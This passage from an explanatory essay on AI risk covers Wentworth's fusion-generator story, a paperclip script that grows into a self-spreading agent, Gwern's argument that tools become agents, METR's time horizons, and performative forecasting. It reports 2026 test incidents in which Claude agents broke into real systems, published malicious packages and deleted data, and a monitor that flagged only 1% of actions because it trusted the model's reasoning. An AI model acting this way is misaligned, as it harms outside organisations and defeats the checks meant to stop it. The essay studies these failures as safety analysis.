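| Starts at 1 in 20 million and halves every 100,000 uses | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Constant at 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

With halving, the expected number of disasters never goes above 2, even after a billion uses. That would be a very good result for car crashes or power cuts, but it leaves only a 14% chance of no disaster, which is far too low if one disaster is already too many. Half of the expected disasters come in the first 100,000 uses, before the risk has fallen at all, so the risk at the start matters more than the eventual decline. To get a 99% chance of no disaster, people would have to start with a risk 200 times lower, or learn 200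 times faster, halving the risk every 500 uses.

Learning that fast would be hard, because people mostly learn about accidents by having them. Near misses help, but a dangerous design that spreads without anyone noticing may not produce any. A commenter called jmh recalled work by the economist Ron Heiner on how people develop rules to protect themselves from large but infrequent risks. People have to follow such rules even when their own experience suggests the rules are unnecessary, since most never see the rare event. Shah and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that severe risks need a radically different approach from most other risks, because people can't wait to see the harm happen before deciding how to prevent it.

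Wentworth's alternative also carries a repeated risk, because developers keep releasing new models and each release is another chance to get the design wrong. If each of 20 releases had a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 82%. A design flaw also affects every user at once, while careless users make their mistakes separately. Still, designers can test a system before releasing it and may understand its hazards better than the people who buy it.

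We can't infer the real risk per use from any of this. If it were one in a trillion, a million uses would be almost perfectly safe even without learning. Wentworth gives no estimate, so he only partly meets Shah's original request.

### Misuse, side effect or misalignment

Years after Wentworth's post, a commenter called Noosphere89 argued that its story was not about misalignment, because GPT-N did what its user asked without seizing power or exploiting a loophole in the request. In Noosphere89's view, the problem came from giving everyone access to a very dangerous technology, which could happen even if researchers had completely solved alignment. Noosphere89 called this misuse, but didn't much like the word.

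The categories that Shah and colleagues use for harm from AI don't settle the matter, because the story fits none of them neatly.

| Category | What it requires | The generator story |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm | Wentworth wants electricity, and the people who build bombs may never have used GPT-N |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | GPT-N could have described the danger if asked, but does not steer towards it |
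| Mistake | A few outputs directly cause harm, and the system does not know that they will | The harm comes later, through other people's decisions |
| Structural risk | Many people or systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm | One question before publication might have prevented it |

Misalignment comes closest to fitting, because Shah and colleagues understand "knowing" so broadly that GPT-N could be said to have known about the bomb and kept quiet. But GPT-N knew only that a conversion was possible. It did not predict what would happen once Wentworth had the plans, and it did not choose its answer with that in mind.

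Put most simply, Wentworth's request has the side effect of making bombs easy to build, and other people then deliberately exploit that. They misuse the generator rather than the AI. A human inventor's work could lead to the same result, and jmh remarked that people could have the whole discussion without mentioning AI.

The classification matters because a search for misalignment would find nothing here. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) illustrates this with the Hawaii chaff flower, a plant that died out because people were building things nearby. An observer reading the builders' minds would have found no thoughts about the plant. Wentworth expects the greatest danger from AI to be that people die as a side effect of some large project, and his examples of such projects include designing a fusion generator.

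Buck, who commented on the later post, considered this much less likely than a disaster in which an AI deceives people. Buck argued that people will be watching for an AI that gathers power, and that it would be strange for them all to miss it unless the AI was trying to hide it. This is a good objection when the AI itself carries out the project, but it is weaker for the generator, because GPT-N gathers no power and does nothing after it answers. People build and spread the generators because they like them.

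### Restricting access

Razied thought the makers of a system like GPT-N should keep it to themselves and use it to work out how to make AI safe. Noosphere89 proposed that developers should not publish a trained model's weights, which would let anyone run it, and should tightly control what people can do with released models. Shah and colleagues also recommend limiting dangerous models to vetted users and monitoring for attempts to misuse them.

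This could lower the expected number of disasters to 0.01 by cutting the number of uses from a million to a thousand, as the last row of the first table shows, without making any single use safer. Asking GPT-N directly for a bomb also becomes harder, but far fewer people benefit from the system.

Wentworth agreed that restricting access is necessary but disagreed that it is enough. In the story he means well, so he would pass the vetting, and monitoring would find nothing suspicious. A small committee that wanted to help the world might ask for the same generator and forget to ask the same question. He expected the same problem with Razied's plan, since people who ask an AI how to make AI safe also need to know how to check the answer.

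### Having the system check its own designs

The bomb in the story is easy to catch. A scaffold could send every design back to GPT-N, ask whether anyone could turn it into a weapon, and show the user the answer. The scaffold's designers would have to think of the question only once. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar "shield" against mistakes by AI systems, which verifies that an action is safe before the system takes it.

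The system needs to know about weapons to warn anyone that the generator could be turned into a bomb. Developers sometimes hope to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, which Shah and colleagues described in 2025 as technically elusive. Even if the removal worked, a model that could still design the generator but had lost its knowledge of bombs could not give that warning.

A fixed list of questions covers only the hazards that the designers thought of. Buck suggested asking the AI a general question: if people take the action it has just proposed, will they be happy with the outcome? Wentworth feared that nobody would ask, because large organisations work badly. He added that a pure text predictor, if asked, would produce whatever text usually follows such a question, without using its knowledge of the world. He also pointed out that people might be happy with a harmful outcome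 because they hadn't noticed the harm.

Another commenter, William_S, asked why anyone should expect an AI to be able to design a working generator but not to answer Buck's question. Ramana Kumar replied that developers can train an AI to design a working generator because they can measure whether it works in a simulation or test run, but they have no way to measure whether people will be happy with the result. This may be the best explanation of how such a system could be very good at engineering but fail to warn people of dangers. It depends on what developers can measure, so better measurements would weaken it.

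William_S thought developers could make some progress by rewarding the system for criticisms that convince people a plan is bad. He recognized that the system might also learn to make good plans sound bad, and that developers would need further rounds of evaluation, or a debate between systems, to tell real problems from invented ones. The system would also be learning to choose its words for their effect on readers, which is the same problem as in the example of the patient and the disease.

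The commenter leogao separates side effects that an AI foresees but doesn't care about from those it fails to foresee. For the first kind, an honest report of what the system knows would be enough. Such a report couldn't warn of the second kind, because the system doesn't know about them. A more careful system would catch some of these, but even a system trying its hardest to protect people would miss others.

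### Checking that the user understands

In a comment on the original post, abramdemski proposed that a system should help only if it believes the user both wants something and understands what it would lead to. If Wentworth asked for a fusion generator, the system would talk to him until he clearly understood and approved of the consequences for society. He would have learned about the bomb before he had a design to post.

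This addresses the ignorance in the story before the irreversible step. But somebody has to decide which consequences are worth discussing. The user will stop reading if the system mentions every conceivable effect of a new generator, so the system needs a way to recognise the important ones. A user who wants a bomb would understand the consequences and approve of them. Wentworth's neighbours would also have to live with the result, but they are not part of the conversation.

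### Giving the system a model of human values

Wentworth concludes that the more complicated the problems a system can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want, and that it should fit its solutions to that model. As abramdemski put it, an agent that had learned Wentworth's values would infer, without being asked, that he didn't really want fusion power in his garage if it put the world at risk.

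Of the four remedies, this one requires the least of the user and the most of the designers. It also brings back the dangers that people hoped to avoid by building a tool. The learned values would only approximate the real ones, and a system that optimized hard for them might exploit the differences. It might also become so confident in its understanding of human values that it stopped accepting correction, or it might manipulate people. Abramdemski listed all three problems and was looking for other solutions because of them.

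It would not be enough for the system to learn what its user wants either, because some users want to build bombs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment need not, in principle, make misuse more likely, but they still consider robust systems, controls on AI and especially good governance essential.

How goal-directed this remedy makes the system depends on how the system uses its model of values. It could use the model to identify properties of a design that people would want to know about, such as how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and print them next to the plans. It would still only be calculating facts about the design, as a route planner does about roads. But if the system predicts what will happen after Wentworth gets the plans, and shows him whichever answer leads to the best future, it has become goal-directed and might withhold the generator from him for good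 reasons.

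## A question-answering model that replies with a program

GPT-N's generator did no harm until people had built it and shared the plans. A text predictor can also answer a question with a computer program, and then someone only has to run it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong essay from early 2022, tells a story about such a program.

### A better way to get paperclips

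The narrator has built a language model with better intuition than any human who ever lived, and sees no reason to fear it. The model has no wants, because its training only shaped it to predict text and answer questions well. It has no memory and no information about the date or who is using it. Each run of the network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought, too little to form a long plan.

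The narrator needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model names two websites that sell them. When the narrator asks for a better way, it replies with a short script that does three things:

1. It asks the model to list ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries it out.
3. It runs that code.

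The model could have written this program without a hidden motive. Its training text included the fact that language models can write simple programs, and the prompt described it as a smart and helpful language model. A program that tries many ideas at once is a sensible reply to someone who has just rejected the obvious answer.

The script would fail as printed. The model has no information about how the narrator runs it, so the script calls it with a made-up command. The script also saves each idea under one name but misspells that name when looking it up, so step 2 would request code to carry out a blank suggestion. A programmer could quickly fix both mistakes.

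The script is easy to read, but a reader can't tell what it will do, because step 3 runs code that doesn't exist yet. The narrator thinks it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders with Amazon, and decides not to run it. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no stake in outcomes, is meant to have scaffolds that people can audit, and a step like this would defeat that purpose.

### From script to agent

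The author then imagines what might have happened if the narrator had run a working version.

| What happens | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| Small programs try out different ideas, and some of them crash | Realistic |
| One copy of the model notices that the copies aren't coordinating, and suggests telling later copies how much time is left | Plausible, because each prompt mentions the script and its goal |
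| Another copy rewrites the original script to make this possible, which adds new layers of programs | Plausible for a model that can edit files |
| The programs spread to other machines, using an old command that shows how to reach them | Plausible, given what later models have done |
| One branch saves its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down | Saving results is routine, but the story assumes the rest |
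| That branch keeps improving until it can kill everyone | The story assumes this |

A scaffold, meaning the programs around a model, turns a predictor into an agent without changing the model. The model's limitations apply to a single run, and the scaffold makes up for them. A database serves as a memory, a list of subtasks serves as a plan, and a program can look up the date and add it to the next prompt. The goal is a phrase at the top of each prompt.

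The author calls even the first script an agent, because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. It would be a poor agent, since it works through its list without checking whether any paperclips have arrived. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for goals only if someone changed it to feed the results of earlier attempts into later prompts, which takes a few more lines of code.

Something like the search for access to other machines has since happened. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic mentions that its model Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched for users' login details.

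The ending is much harder to believe. The author says that the model at the centre is no smarter than before, so all the improvement must come from organising its answers better. Good organisation can achieve a lot, as companies show, but copies of one model share the same blind spots, and mistakes build up in long chains of code. The author admits that the whole thing might have crashed, but replies that only one branch needs to survive. But a branch could survive without becoming able to outwit everyone.

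### Danger without desire

In the title, the tiger stands for "optimality", meaning how good the model's answers are, and the teeth stand for agents, which turn good answers into harm. A capable agent would be very good at getting paperclips, so a model that is good enough at open-ended questions will sometimes propose building such an agent, even if it doesn't want paperclips or want to become an agent. The author compares this with how people acquired the means to destroy themselves. People who were very good at pursuing other aims discovered the secrets of DNA and brought engineered viruses within reach, though none of them made those discoveries as part of a plot to end the human race.

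The author thinks banning the script would not help much. If the narrator forbids the model to call itself, its answer is to use another model. If the narrator asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, its advice helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, and the wrong instructions could turn that technology against everyone. If the narrator sticks to improving ordinary technology, computers get better and someone else builds a dangerous AI.

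These examples make a good case that a system without desires can propose dangerous plans, but they are less convincing about how often it would. Two websites are a good answer for anyone who needs paperclips, and a system that understood the request might have stopped there. The story also depends on a model whose answers are much better than the text it learned from. A predictor tends to write what a person would have written, as Donald Hobson pointed out when discussing the fusion generator. The author grants that nothing in the training selected for answers this good, and calls it "pure coincidence" that one of them is a self-improving agent.

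Reinforcement learning makes this part of the story easier to believe because it rewards answers that work, even if no person would have thought of them. Developers now rely on it to train models in programming and mathematics.

But the narrator doesn't run the script, so nothing bad happens. The author accepts that the model's lack of goals gives people real protection here. Refusing would have been much harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the narrator to run the code, but the model makes no such attempt and just answers the next question.

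The author first replies that agents will always be an accessible tool, so turning one down doesn't put them out of reach. The second reply is that danger returns in different answers, as it does with the factory and the better computers. This is true but has little to do with AI, since human engineers also improve computers. The first reply depends on how many people would turn down a useful agent, and why.

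### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that few people would choose tool AIs over agents. Karnofsky had already replied to the worry that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did, but Gwern's argument applies even if people only want to save time and money.

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. If a person's oversight takes half the time of each decision by a share-trading program, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed of the whole process.

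The faster a tool gets, the larger the share of the total time a human check takes up. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to write some software and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Skipping the check saves a sixth of the time. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 15 minutes, and skipping the check saves two thirds of the time.

People may also stop being much help as reviewers. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

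A company can also make a system goal-directed without removing any person. YouTube once recommended videos automatically by predicting what someone would watch next. It then changed what the system selected for by switching to a reinforcement learning method that takes account of a recommendation's later effects. The lead researcher called this YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

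Gwern suspects that even Google Maps is a "secret agent", because Google surely tests different versions and keeps the ones people use most. That would mean Google and its software together select for an effect on drivers, much as a thermostat and its designers together aim for a warm room. The testing wouldn't make the route calculation itself goal-directed.

The technical half of Gwern's argument is that agents also learn better. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each measurement shows only whether the material has melted. It needs roughly a thousand measurements if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each temperature to halve the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about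 log(1/ε).

Gwern's example of learning by acting is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that people never had. Practice is even more important for a robot arm, because a set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips.

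Gwern finds similar choices inside neural networks. Some networks select which parts of an input to focus on, or how long to keep computing. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

However, a network that chooses which words of a sentence to focus on doesn't do so to change anything outside itself. If choosing words made a program an agent, almost any modern translation program would be one. The program with the thermometer does choose its actions for their effects, but only to learn about one material. These examples show that choosing helps a system learn, not that it needs a goal in the wider world. Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, only layers, and that a system can do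 more the more layers it controls. This is most convincing for systems that learn from experiments, since they could use more equipment and computing power.

### What people did with language models

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists released programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which worked much like the paperclip script. These programs used a chat model to split a goal into tasks, worked through the tasks and fed the results back to the model. They attracted a lot of interest but often got stuck in loops.

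Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a figure called the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

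Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is one half. If *h* were 12 hours and *b* were 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks but only a third of 24-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

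*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue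 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times were consistently off. Equal multiples may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

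METR tests each model inside a scaffold that gives it tools and manages the loop, so these results measure agents. People are choosing to let models act, as the economic half of Gwern's argument predicts. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, people use that model more autonomously than any earlier one. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions that the user hasn't already allowed. Claude Code asks the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row.

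People haven't left the loop altogether, partly because agents do worse on ordinary work than on tests. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is consistent with Gwern's argument that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

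The technical half has done well where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a test that gave models no external tools. Epoch suggests the test was an exception because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work without tools, though it had too little data to be sure.

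There is less evidence that models are good at choosing what to investigate, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at research as a whole. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers people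 and AI working together, so it doesn't show that models choose good experiments by themselves.

### Breaking into real systems during a test

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each model had to get into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of information. Anthropic explained in July that it had left the method open. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products, which is normal for such tests.

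These models were acting as agents. They chose their own steps towards a goal and carried them out for 10 to 34 hours per run, with no person approving each step. The incidents are therefore not evidence that a system that only displays its answers would do the same.

Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside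 systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they explained away evidence that the internet was real and kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. In reruns with clearer signs that the setting was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm but did much the same things. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

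As in the paperclip story, a system can do serious harm without wanting anything beyond its assigned task. But the strength of the search was only one cause of the harm in the Mythos 5 incident. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks its models differ in how readily they push past boundaries mainly because of flawed training exercises, some of which let models earn rewards by cheating. It is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

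Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. The same precaution would not have prevented another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

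If the same models had only displayed each step, someone would have had to approve publishing the malicious package. That person would also have been the slow and expensive part of the process that Gwern describes, over a run of up to 34 hours. Anthropic tested whether automatic checks could have done the job. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A separate monitor, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

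## A forecaster whose published predictions change what happens

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models did damage by acting online. A system that only publishes numbers can also do damage if people act on them. Suppose a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail. Depositors leave their money in the bank if the estimate is low, but if it is high, they rush to withdraw their money, which can bring down even a sound bank.

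Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. That seems slightly too strong, since a forecast has no effect if nobody acts on it.

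### Three forecasts that come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run as an example. The following version has invented numbers. Let *q* be the chance of failure that the newspaper prints, and suppose that the true chance, once people have read it, is

*f*(*q*) = 0.05 + 0.9(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

The bank then has a 5% chance of failing even if the newspaper prints 0%, and a 5% chance of surviving even if it prints 100%. Depositors react most strongly to changes in the forecast when it is near 50%.

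| Printed forecast | True chance of failure afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.049 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.056 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 0.126 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 85.6% | 0.126 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.056 |
| 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.049 |

Three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are exactly right once people have read them: 5.9%, 50% and 94.1%. To calculate the squared error, count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, and square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the true chance is *p*, this comes on average to

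(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here (*q* − *p*)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast. The forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% have the same expected error, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that lets the bank survive.

The forecasts with the lowest expected error are slightly wrong. If the newspaper prints 1.4%, the true chance is 5.1%. Compared with printing 5.9%, this mismatch adds 0.0013 to the expected error, but the bank's fate becomes easier to predict, which subtracts 0.0076. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would therefore understate the risk to the bank by printing 1.4% or overstate it by printing 98.6%.

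### What happens when engineers retrain the model

Perdomo and colleagues treat the data as dependent on the model. Let *L*(*a*, *b*) be the average error of model *b* on the data that results when people use model *a*.

- Model *a* is stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so *L*(*a*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*a*, *b*) for every *b*.
- Model *a* is optimal if it has the lowest error after its own effects, so *L*(*a*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *b*) for every *b*.

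In the bank example, the three self-consistent forecasts are stable, while 1.4% and 98.6% are optimal.

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the error curve bends upwards at the least, and β is how fast its slope can change at the most. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be less than 1. In other words, raising the forecast by one percentage point must always change the true chance by less than one point.

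The bank example violates this condition, because when the forecast is near 50%, each extra point raises the true chance of failure by 1.35 points. Retraining still settles on a forecast, but which one depends on the starting forecast. Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like this one, and every year its engineers replace the forecast with the share of those banks that failed the year before. If they start at 45%, the forecast falls to 43%, then 41%, and reaches 6% after 12 years, whereas if they start at 55%, it climbs to 94%.

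Other reactions can keep retraining from ever settling. Suppose regulators rescue every bank with a failure forecast of 50% or more, and all the other banks fail. The engineers' forecasts would then alternate between 0% and 100% forever and be completely wrong each time. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with this pattern.

### Harm without a goal

The newspaper's engineers copy a number from last year's records. This procedure doesn't compare forecasts by their effects, so the forecaster is goal-free, but 94% of the banks can still fail. The failures are a side effect, like the crowded streets that route planners cause.

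Perdomo and colleagues describe a more ordinary case. A lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the lender charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Medical predictions can come true in a similar way when doctors act on them.

Checking the forecasts against the outcomes won't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find models whose predictions shape the data, even though no efficient test can distinguish those predictions from the true outcomes. The newspaper could therefore truthfully advertise that its 94% forecasts are right.

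Because the retrained forecaster has no goals, it doesn't try to make banks more predictable, which would be worse. It stops changing wherever its forecasts match the outcomes, unlike a travel-time model that sends drivers down predictable roads to keep its errors small. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the extreme case of making people more predictable, in which an AI threatens human survival because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

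### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by Abram Demski, is about whether training would produce such a system. A company builds a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and its staff argue about what the machine will do. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it would need some way to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to look more like past observations, so it might cycle through predictions without ever reaching a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making surprising things happen.

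Demski didn't mean any of these characters to be right, and remains very uncertain about the answer. In a later discussion, Demski suggested that the line between searching for self-fulfilling predictions and finding them by accident is blurry. For example, a person might often ask the machine what they are going to do, and tend to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the pattern gets stronger. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction, although the machine isn't searching for one.

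Readers also disagreed about whether the machine would recognise its own predictions as a cause of events. One argued that it would have no special knowledge of itself, just as people don't understand neurons merely because they have brains. Another replied that training favours simple networks, and that a network would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself making them.

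This matters if the machine has to work out how to influence people, but training might also favour influence in a system that doesn't represent anything.

### Rewarding influence by accident

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with very simple learners. In the paper's terms, an incentive to change the data is present if doing so would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the training method can detect it, and hidden if not.

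In one test, the learner has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other number stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. This guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces later error. Ordinary training, which counts only the current error, almost never led to the higher guess.

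Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, learners now often made the higher guess. The researchers still measured error the same way, but the new step kept the learners with the best results, and some of those had done well by making their own task easier.

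A second test is a game that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a point on the next turn. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points per turn, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers set up the training to count only the current turn, which should lead the learner to defect. Population-based training often produced cooperators anyway, even when it selected learners after every turn. One likely reason is that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous turn and is collecting the extra point.

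Q-learning, a standard method, could make the same mistake without any selection between learners. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers had given it an artificial memory and a particular starting position.

The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system had to predict which article a user would click on. Seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in that type, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With 20 learners, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. Above 60% accuracy, systems from population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate systems from ordinary training. Less accurate ones had changed them less.

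The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how large they are in real services. It does show that a harmless training method can become harmful when someone adds a competition to it. A newspaper that tried 20 forecasting systems and kept the ones with the best records would be running a similar competition. In the bank example, the newspaper would tend to keep a system that prints 1.4% over an honest one that prints 5.9%.

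Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence would benefit a different learner. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although with ten learners and selection after every turn, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It didn't help in the news simulation.

Hudson lists four ways training could produce a forecaster that exploits its influence. One is competition of this kind, including competition between companies. Another is that the network itself searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A network trained on historical data might also learn to seek accuracy, and then use its influence once people start reading its forecasts. Finally, future developers might use training methods that don't work by small adjustments.

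### Language models as forecasters

Language models now forecast well enough for this to matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that performs about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of real events made better forecasts than larger models without this training. The test included 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

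*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained GPT-OSS-120b with five different rewards. The questions concerned news events 7 to 90 days ahead, but the outcomes were already settled when the model was trained. Rewarding low squared error produced the lowest squared error, while rewarding a logarithmic score produced probabilities that best matched how often events happened. So the choice of reward affects a forecaster even when its forecasts can't change what happens.

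Training a forecaster only on events that are already over is a safeguard. Scientist AI is meant to get similar protection from consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a model for what happens after people use its outputs. But a developer loses the safeguard by retraining a forecaster on events that its own published forecasts have influenced, or by keeping whichever version's published forecasts were most accurate. The safeguard also would not address Hudson's worry about a network that has learned to seek accuracy.

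### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with a coin toss:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whether or not the answer turns out to be right.
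3. If the coin lands tails, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

An answer can affect people only when the reward is already fixed at zero, so manipulating them does not increase the oracle's reward. The oracle's best answer is its prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and would try to escape.

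The design would also help the newspaper's goal-free forecaster. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing. If engineers trained the forecaster only on banks whose forecasts nobody had read, it would predict 5%, even if its previous forecast had been 55%. Printing the 5% forecast would raise the true chance to about 5.7%, so the forecast would be slightly too low but wouldn't set off a run.

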